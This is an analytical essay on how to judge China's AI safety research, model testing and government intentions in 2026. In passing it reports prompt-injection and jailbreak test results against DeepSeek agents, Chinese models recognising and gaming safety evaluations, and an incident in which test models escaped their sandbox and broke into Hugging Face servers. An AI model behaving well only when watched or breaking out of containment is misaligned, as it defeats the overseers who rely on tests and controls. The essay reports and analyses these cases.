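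Other evidence suggests that the true share is well above the minimum. Remler reports that China's internet regulator keeps a register of AI products offered to the public and requires each one to pass a security assessment first. According to ChinAI, CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, has also invited companies to register for a 2026 round of safety assessments. The dispute over how much Chinese companies test is partly about what *anquan* means. If any assessment of *anquan* counts as a safety test, companies may have tested nearly every model behind a public Chinese chatbot. But an assessment can consist largely of checking that a chatbot will not insult the Party. The 2025 CAICT results that ChinAI relayed covered hallucination, and all 15 models made things up more than 10% of the time. If a safety test has to concern biological weapons or loss of control, the share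 could be very small.

The total of 857 models is also hard to interpret because developers often release one model in many sizes. A company that released ten models and published thorough tests of only the largest would score 10%, the same as a company that tested one obscure model out of ten and ignored its best. The review goes back to 2021, when few companies anywhere published such results. A figure for each company's most capable model in each of the past two years would be more useful than the 3.6%.

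The figure also can't show that Chinese companies are unusually secretive, since SemiAnalysis reviewed only Chinese ones. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026) reports the AI Index's finding that most frontier models, whatever their origin, come without standard measures of safety. According to a Fudan University analysis of the same index, major developers' average score on a transparency scale fell from 58 to 40. Chinese companies might still do worse than American ones, and probably do for their best models, but the review would have to include American companies to show it.

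The low rate of publication matters even if private testing is common, because outsiders can't check or learn from unpublished tests, and buyers can't consider them when choosing a model. Developers had published only nine results out of 857 by launch day, so people who adopted a new Chinese model almost always did so without any test results from its developer.

### Running the models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test the model on their own computers without waiting for the developer's results. They can give it thousands of dangerous requests and record how often it complies. They can also retrain it slightly to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. The British physicists who measured the T-3 tokamak in 1969 needed an invitation and five tonnes of equipment, but anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without telling the company.

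Concordia runs the broadest programme of this kind in China. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes Concordia's platform, which began publishing quarterly reports in 2025 and follows models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Every model is given the same tests, so the results can be compared across developers, unlike those from the companies' own assessments. Repeating the tests should reveal trends.

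The trends are less clear than the headlines suggest. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and on 12 August it announced that its risk indices had risen "severalfold" because several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise may therefore come from the new version, unless Concordia also scored the older models on it. Thresholds can also exaggerate changes. Suppose an index counts the models that can finish 50% of a set of tasks. If one model already qualifies and five others improve from 48% to 52%, the index rises from one to six although the models have barely changed. The danger might still have grown severalfold, but the scores behind the index are needed to tell.

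The American government's tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In autumn 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. In one test, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks, such as handling a user's email, and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions. In another test, CAISI used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, and the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

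The second result is easier to interpret than the first because it gives both rates. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 6% against 0.5%, or 60% against 5%, and the difference would matter to a company deciding whether to use DeepSeek for its email. Still, the two results agree, and the gaps are too large for small differences in method to explain, so they are good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards in mid-2025 were much weaker than those of leading American companies.

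*Red Lines* collects other people's tests. Remler thinks Americans should ask what Chinese models can do instead of how far behind they are, since a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if an American one is better. This approach would also have helped with the estimates of Soviet missiles. He relies heavily on CyBench, a set of exercises from professional hacking competitions in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. By his account, Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking could handle common attacks but needed human help with complicated ones, while OpenAI's GPT-5 could do some of the work of a mid-level specialist on its own. He thought Chinese models could reach that level sometime in 2026.

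His chart of a "widening" gap between the two countries deserves some doubt. It uses the highest score available at each date from Concordia, CAISI and the published reports of Anthropic and xAI. Concordia gave every model the same standard software and only 30 steps, so a model could not solve a problem that needed more. The American companies used their own software, presumably designed to get the best results from their models, and ran 35 to 40 of the exercises. Part of the gap could therefore come from different test conditions. With so few exercises, each one also changes a score by two or three percentage points.

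The report is also careless in places. The summary lists Baidu among China's seven leading developers, but the main text lists ByteDance instead. Remler writes that DeepSeek-R1 refuses harmful hacking requests less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5 "despite matching their technical capabilities". It is very unlikely to have matched both, since his own chart shows American models setting several new records between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. The lower refusal rate is still worrying, and it is consistent with CAISI's findings.

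### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it is tested directly, a problem that the physicists measuring plasma in Moscow did not face. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratory Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect when they were being evaluated. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

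If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, then

measured failure rate = real failure rate × (1 − share of tests it recognises)

A model that misbehaves 10% of the time in real use, but recognises 60% of tests and behaves well in those, would fail only 4% of tests. The effect on trends is worse, because repeated tests could show failures falling from 10% to 4% over a year in which the model had become better at recognising tests but no safer. Real models will not be so consistent. Testers can also make their tests more realistic, which Chinese researchers are working on too. But a falling failure rate is now weaker evidence of progress than it was when models did not recognise tests.

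Even a perfect test covers only the model that the tester has. A company may add filters to its own service that are missing from the downloaded weights, so the weights can look more dangerous than the product. The most capable models may never be released. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers three futures for China's strongest systems, including one in which the models stay inside laboratories and ministries and outsiders hear only rumours.

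Test results also reveal little about what a company did before release. Weak safeguards might mean that it never tested the model, or that it found the weakness and launched anyway because a competitor was about to. Test results are poor evidence of research skill too. Some of the best Chinese safety researchers work at universities, and a nearby developer may not use their methods. Similarly, measurements at Chernobyl could not have shown how much Soviet reactor scientists knew. Because papers are better evidence of research skill and tests are better evidence about products, their results can differ without either being wrong.

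### How old the picture is

The delay that troubled Cold War readers has almost disappeared. The abstracting services of the 1950s took six to eighteen months, but *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) summarized a week of Chinese AI news the day after the week ended. An AI agent compiled and drafted most of the digest from 132 stories, about half of them in Chinese, and Peng then checked and edited it.

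Anything that needs judgement still takes longer:

| Source | Latest material covered | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng's weekly digest | 10 October 2026 | 11 October 2026 | 1 day |
| SemiAnalysis review | 15 September 2026 | 9 October 2026 | 24 days |
| Concordia's paper count | April 2026 | 14 July 2026 | About 11 weeks |
| CAISI's test of DeepSeek's most secure model | Model released 28 May 2025 | Autumn 2025 | About 4 months |

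An eleven-week delay is short compared with those for Soviet journals, but what matters is how much changes in that time. The CIA was writing about the BESM-6 computer in 1966, and Soviet climate scientists were still using one in the 1980s, so a report on it could arrive eighteen months late and still describe a machine that would be in service for years. The Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026. Willison (2026) noted the arrival of GLM-5.4 in late November. The version number advanced one step about every ten weeks, so a safety assessment that takes four months may describe a model that the company has already replaced, perhaps twice.

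A late test remains useful to people who still use old weights they have downloaded, but it is much less useful to an official who wants to know what Chinese developers can do now.

Open weights can also arrive late. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own online service on 23 October 2026 and, as Willison reported, promised to release the weights by 4 November. For those twelve days, outsiders could send the model questions but could not retrain it or examine its internals. A company could withhold weights for much longer.

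Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. By June 2026 the department had published three, all weeks or months late. By his account the technical work was already complete, so some of the delay was unnecessary. But three days is probably too short. Testers need time to get unfamiliar software working properly, and a model that performs badly because of a faulty set-up looks less dangerous than it is. Publishing a provisional result within a week and a fuller one later would mostly avoid both long delays and rushed tests.

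Faster reporting helps only if people read the reports. Cognitive Revolution describes a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to read and report on American discussion of AI safety every day. But when a safety institute opened at China's leading university, no American outlet covered it. Sinkov worried about a similar imbalance between Soviet and American readers.

### Countries that few people follow

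No organisation seems to publish a regular count, newsletter or set of model tests devoted to AI safety research in Russia. CSET's broad survey can sort papers by country, and newsletters occasionally mention Russian companies, but far less effort goes into tracking Russia than China. This is probably because people watch the countries that build the strongest models. According to Blockport, the AI Index counted 50 top-tier models from the United States and 30 from China for 2025.

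That is a reasonable way to spend a small budget, but it makes the lack of reports about Russia uninformative. If nobody would report good safety research or bad practice there even if it existed, then by Zlotnick's rule the lack of reports should not change anyone's estimate of either. Sber, a large Russian bank, has released open-weight models that anyone could run through the tests used on DeepSeek's models.

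Smaller AI powers also get less attention than China. South Korea has more AI patents per person than any other country, according to AI News, and developers in France and the United Arab Emirates have published the weights of capable models. A faulty model from any of these countries could cause harm abroad.

Without figures for other countries, people may see a rise to 57 papers a month as a sign of China's exceptional commitment to safety, or a publication rate of 3.6% as a sign of exceptional negligence. SemiAnalysis could find out how unusual the 3.6% rate is by repeating its review for nine American, European and Korean companies, which would require only their public web pages.

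## Judging China's intentions from what it says and does about AI safety

Paper counts and model tests are weak evidence of what China's leaders intend, and official Chinese statements seem to conflict. In September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed American warnings about AI as "fearmongering", but in November the Communist Party's theory journal warned that AI might threaten human survival.

### Rival readings

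Some observers believe that Chinese officials are increasingly afraid of losing control of AI. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, made this case in Time magazine in August 2025, citing government actions as well as speeches. For example, regulators required companies to assess generative AI products before offering them to the public, and the national emergency response plan listed AI alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Concordia also makes its case in person, and sent a delegation to brief OpenAI's staff in October 2026, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026).

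Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, are more guarded. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, they studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, which prominent experts launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. They concluded that these experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophes, but that the government, whose immediate priority was economic growth, probably backed them mainly to gain a voice in international discussions.

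Singer and colleagues suggested watching the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July to see how seriously top leaders would treat the safety of frontier models and whether concrete commitments would follow. The government used the conference to announce a global plan for governing AI, and in 2026 President Xi Jinping attended for the first time. His attendance doesn't necessarily show concern about safety, since a leader who cared only about the AI industry would also have had good reason to go.

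Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, thinks that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to catch up. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before a summit in May 2026, he argued that China wants access to American technology and would not negotiate over safety in good faith. He recommended keeping export controls off the agenda while tightening them. His main evidence was the two countries' only previous official meeting on AI, in Geneva in 2024, to which the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about controls on AI chips.

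The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same meeting but concludes only that the two sides had expected different conversations. That conclusion is safer because the controls hurt China whether or not its leaders worry about AI, so Chinese diplomats would probably have complained either way. Their complaints are therefore weak evidence, by Zlotnick's rule, about whether China's leaders worry about AI.

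McGuire also writes that the Chinese government had long sought such a dialogue. A speaker from the Biden administration remembered it differently in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. The speaker said that Beijing's first response was "essentially a cold shoulder", and that Beijing changed its mind after realising that the world expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose. If that is right, the motive was more likely diplomatic standing than access to chips, at least at first.

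A third suspicion is that when China talks about safety, it mostly means political control. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) is an essay for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological competition. Lee argues that Americans debate safety and speed, while Chinese officials mainly debate control and speed, because the Party wants people to adopt AI quickly without weakening its own control of information. The government aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new AI devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

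Lee says the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator favor control, while the economic planning commission and the industry ministry favor speed. A smaller group, which includes Shanghai AI Lab, worries about frontier risks but has much less power. She concedes that the two sides overlap, and the overlap has grown since she wrote. In November, for example, after officials announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, a planning commission official said that no single company or country could tackle AI safety alone.

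Her clearest evidence is an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that lists six kinds of AI risk. Chen began with political security, giving the example of a fake recording of a leader that sets off unrest. But preventing unrest is Chen's job. A health minister might have begun with biological weapons, so the order of the list is better evidence of his ministry's priorities than of the government's.

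Other observers doubt that China has one overriding aim for AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are racing in different directions because of Beijing's policies and limits on the industry. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, says that Xi expects AI to improve a huge number of industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether it brings artificial general intelligence closer.

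In *China's Approach to AI*, Haiqing Yu (2026), an academic who studies Chinese technology, describes a state that supplies the energy, data centres and training, and then lets companies compete. Yu calls this "managed pluralism". On this view, different actors in China can want different things from AI. DeepSeek may want general AI while a provincial official wants a data centre.

These readings conflict less than their proponents suggest. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke points out that a party obsessed with control has little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked. Evidence that Beijing cares about political control therefore does not count against the view that it fears losing control of AI, and its concern for political control may even explain that fear.

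### Who is speaking

Xi's statements carry the most authority, because officials have to follow them. In Shanghai in July 2026 he made four recommendations, the first on openness and innovation and the second on awareness of risk and keeping AI safe and controllable. In Washington in September he called for human control of AI, and the same idea appears in the official Chinese account of his November meeting with President Trump. This repetition suggests that human control is settled policy. It does not show what the policy requires, since any company would say that its models are under control. Lee reasonably asks whose control Xi means.

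The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, carries less authority than Xi but much more than any expert. Its essay of 16 November, Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sheehan judged this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

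The warning comes at the end of a long paragraph, after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay also criticizes export controls and exclusive clubs of countries. It appeared three days before Xi met Trump, when China had a diplomatic reason to sound responsible. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Some Chinese readers take the term translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of progress. That meaning fits the essay less well, because Qing Yuan also describes advanced AI agents as continually evolving by themselves and links the explosion to goals that people did not expect. Western safety researchers use the term in much the same way.

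A follow-up article on *Qiushi*'s website recommended setting safety limits that nobody may cross, while leaving industry room to experiment. It said countries should build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It did not propose slowing AI development. Someone who thought a catastrophe was close would probably have started with something more urgent.

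The national AI Safety Governance Framework has less political weight than *Qiushi* but matters more to companies, because it comes from the committee that writes technical standards for them. Version 3.0 came out in September 2026. The first version, in 2024, had already mentioned AI that might try to seize control from humans, although *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes the risk of losing control as an explicit addition in version 3.0. The new text is therefore less of a breakthrough, but better evidence of lasting concern. The earlier versions also came out in September, so the timing of version 3.0 had little to do with that month's summit.

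The AI safety association's relationship with the government is unclear, and it has no apparent power over companies. It does not test models itself, though some of its member institutes do. Its English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. This difference fits Singer and colleagues' view that the association's main job is to represent China abroad, though it may only reflect the English habit of calling such bodies safety institutes. Its well-connected experts include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

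State think tanks are further from power. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. This think tank has close ties to Chen's ministry, so both kinds of fear can be voiced within the security establishment. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the warning and cautions that such experts do not speak for the government.

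The views of individual scientists are the weakest evidence of government policy. The CIA once mistook the enthusiasm of Soviet cyberneticists for the government's intentions. Even a scientist's sincere views may not reflect policy, because officials can choose which sincere people speak abroad, as Soviet officials could with research on nuclear winter.

### What the foreign ministry was rejecting

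The charge of "fearmongering" came from China's foreign ministry, so it deserves more weight than a think tank's essay. But the ministry was responding to a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for a coordinated slowdown. Rao's (2026) headline, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, includes both parts of the Chinese position.

Official writers had treated loss of control as a real risk before the ministry spoke. In July, Zhong Yan's article on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026), described an incident from that month. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently looking for material on the test. Zhong wrote that more and more people regarded loss of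 control as a real danger, and argued for governing AI faster rather than stopping its development.

Official publications therefore treated the danger as serious in July and again in November. Chinese leaders are unlikely to have stopped believing in it in September and then changed their minds again. The ministry was more likely rejecting the slowdown than the risk.

Zhong's article also shows why sincerity is hard to judge from such texts. Zhong blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market and presented the incident as proof. Either an official frightened by the incident or one pleased to see an American company embarrassed could have written the article.

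### The 2026 talks with the United States

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI after a two-year break. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no resulting joint statement, project or set of rules. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from spreading to groups outside government control. Chinese experts suggested a wider agenda. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wanted technical exchanges on testing and a way to communicate about incidents, because one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack by the other.

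Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted in *AI Safety* that Xi's visit to Washington that September would produce little agreement. The presidents did agree on a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said that he and Xi wanted some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

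China accepted no published limit on developing AI, as McGuire had predicted, but neither did the United States. Before the September meeting, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting the dialogue drift towards global governance. Nobody can tell whether Beijing would have made a serious concession, because Washington does not seem to have asked for one. The results fit all the rival readings about equally well.

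The talks may be more useful as a source of information. Former American officials argue in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and weaknesses. Chinese officials can presumably learn the same things about the United States.

### What the actions cost

A costly signal is an action that an insincere party would be unlikely to take because it requires giving up something of value. The sacrifice alone is weak evidence of sincerity, since an insincere company would also make it if it gained enough from the action in some other way.

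Zlotnick's rule shows why some actions are stronger evidence of intent than others. In an example with invented numbers, an analyst starts by thinking there is an even chance that a company is serious about preventing harm. If 80% of serious companies would open a safety department, and 60% of the others would do it for show, a new department raises that chance to only 57%. If 30% of serious companies would weaken their own product to prevent misuse, but only 10% of the others would, seeing a company do this raises the chance from even to 75%.

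Each of the main Chinese steps of autumn 2026 has an innocent explanation and a self-serving one:

| Action | Innocent explanation | Self-serving explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training | It wanted to stop criminals from misusing the model | It wanted to avoid trouble with regulators and foreign customers |
| Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights in stages, after security reviews | It wanted to find dangers before release became irreversible | It could sell access while nobody else could run the model |
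| ByteDance set up a safety and alignment department | More capable AI agents need more safety research | A department helps with recruitment and reputation |
| China agreed to a channel for AI incidents | Officials feared that an accident could look like an attack | The channel costs almost nothing until someone has to use it |

Moonshot made the clearest sacrifice. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that removing the material had cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Losing those points mattered somewhat, because such scores bring prestige in China. In September, Zhou Li (2026) celebrated GLM-5.3's 84.5 points on another cybersecurity test as the best result in the world, ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic.

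Moonshot's customers may have cared much less. A company that buys a model to write ordinary software loses little if the model is worse at breaking into computers. Moonshot also had a legal reason for caution, because that month's draft export controls covered malicious code. It had probably chosen its training data before the draft appeared, but it may have known the controls were coming. Its decision is good evidence that it was willing to accept some loss to reduce misuse, but weak evidence about how it would deal with a model that escaped control.

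Zhipu was willing to delay releasing GLM-5.3's full weights, but not to withhold them permanently. AI Safety in China noted the staged release on 10 September, and by 23 September Zhou was listing the model among those whose full weights were public. Alibaba kept its more powerful model closed, but that would be a stronger signal if the company did not also make money by selling access to it.

ByteDance's safety and alignment department was the cheapest of the company actions. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that the news first came from an internal email. This counts slightly in the company's favour, because a company that only wanted publicity would have announced the department. Two days later, however, AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reported that ByteDance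 was publicly recruiting ten researchers for it. Even at a million dollars each, they would cost less than 0.01% of ByteDance's 2024 revenue of more than $150 billion.

Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* calls the department the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory. But ByteDance had reportedly formed another department for AI data and safety in August, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). An analyst counting safety departments could record two new ones in three months without knowing what either was allowed to do. Knowing whether the safety staff can stop a release would be much more informative.

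The incident channel could later provide credible evidence of China's intentions. If Beijing used it to report a Chinese accident before anyone abroad had noticed, it would be disclosing something damaging to itself, which would be hard to dismiss as public relations. The Soviet government, by contrast, hid reactor accidents even from the operators of similar reactors.

Tencent and DeepSeek took a different kind of risk by bringing in outside testers. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent tests of frontier risks, which no major Chinese AI company had done before. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Agreeing to such tests is some evidence of confidence, as was Artsimovich's invitation to the British laser team, but the evidence is weaker if the company chooses the tester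 and can keep a bad result private.

Several companies took these steps within a few months, which suggests a common cause. Thorbecke attributes them to pressure from the debate abroad and, increasingly, from within China. If officials told the companies to act, the steps are better evidence of what the officials want than of what the companies believe. An order from a Chinese regulator to hold back a leading domestic model because people might lose control of it would be even stronger evidence, but no such order seems to be public.

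### Assuming that China races as America does

Thompson often hears Americans argue that the United States can slow down only if China does, and China will not, so the United States cannot. He says people in the AI industry have often defended American strategy this way just after telling him they were not experts on China.

This argument usually assumes that Chinese leaders are trying to build superintelligence first. Sheehan's account of Xi's industrial aims suggests otherwise, and China may lack the computing power to compete with the United States in any case. McGuire estimates that in 2026 it would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect general AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect software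 that rapidly improves itself. She notes that each vision suits its country's strengths, since China is strong in manufacturing and the United States has more chips.

But some Chinese companies are racing. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic think tank in Washington, told Thompson that Chinese companies take general AI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot name general AI as a goal, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". An American who assumes that these laboratories resemble American ones may be largely right, but may still misjudge the government.

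Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, reasons much as the Americans do. In a post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he expects AI to match his own specialist programming skills within a year. He keeps working because other companies would build such systems even if he stopped, and writes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race."

### Assuming that China fears what Western researchers fear

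Western safety researchers can make the opposite mistake when Chinese sources use familiar terms. "Human control" could mean that people can switch off a dangerous machine, or that the Party can decide what information the machine gives people. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it is easy to notice only one meaning. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Chinese idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one.

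Even people who use the same terms to discuss AI safety may not have the same concerns. Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can build on American work on alignment and security. A laboratory could believe that loss of control is a serious problem but do little about it because it expects someone else to solve it. Observers could then mistake its lack of alignment papers for indifference.

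Some Chinese thinkers reject the usual Western remedy of giving AI human values. *What's left for us after AI?* (Bertrand, 2026) introduces Zhao Tingyang, a prominent philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who thinks that doing so "may very well be a suicidal mistake". Zhao fears catastrophe, but someone searching for support for alignment research might count him as an opponent of safety.

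Analysts can also exaggerate the differences. A philosopher does not set policy, and Qing Yuan's warning about AI with unexpected goals would be familiar to any Western safety researcher. Chinese and Western fears of losing control of AI overlap but are not identical.

### How Chinese writers hear calls to slow down

Chinese readers had access to the American warnings. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, translated a September report in which the state-run Global Times relayed fears among Anthropic researchers that uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Many Chinese writers doubted the motive for proposing a slowdown. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, says that Beijing saw the calls for one as an attempt to hold China back.

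Anthropic's other positions made that suspicion easy to hold. A research centre at Fudan University noted that on 14 May, during the Beijing summit, the company had published a report on the importance of advanced chips. The report warned that Chinese laboratories might use loopholes in export controls to come within a few months of American models. Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for a coordinated slowdown.

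A Chinese analyst can look for costly signals in Anthropic's proposal too. Slowing down would cost Anthropic sales, but it can also protect the leader's position, and chip controls hurt Chinese laboratories far more than they hurt Anthropic. Anthropic may have wanted careful developers to have a secure lead so that they had time to test their systems, or it may have wanted to stay ahead for its own benefit. The Chinese analyst has little more evidence for deciding between these explanations than an American analyst has about Moonshot's motives.

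Liu fears that a few companies will control the best AI, and he particularly does not want Anthropic to be one of them. He sees cheap, open models as protection against this. A Western safety researcher may see releasing such models openly as reckless, because nobody can recall the weights.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was more willing to cooperate. She wanted the two countries to exchange information on incidents and methods of testing models, but said China would not let the United States define the framework alone. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said self-improving AI would require international cooperation to keep the world safe.

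American politics gave Chinese officials another reason to doubt that the offer of a slowdown was serious. Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. Chinese state media treated the proposed slowdown as a plot to help the United States, calling it a "Cold War playbook".
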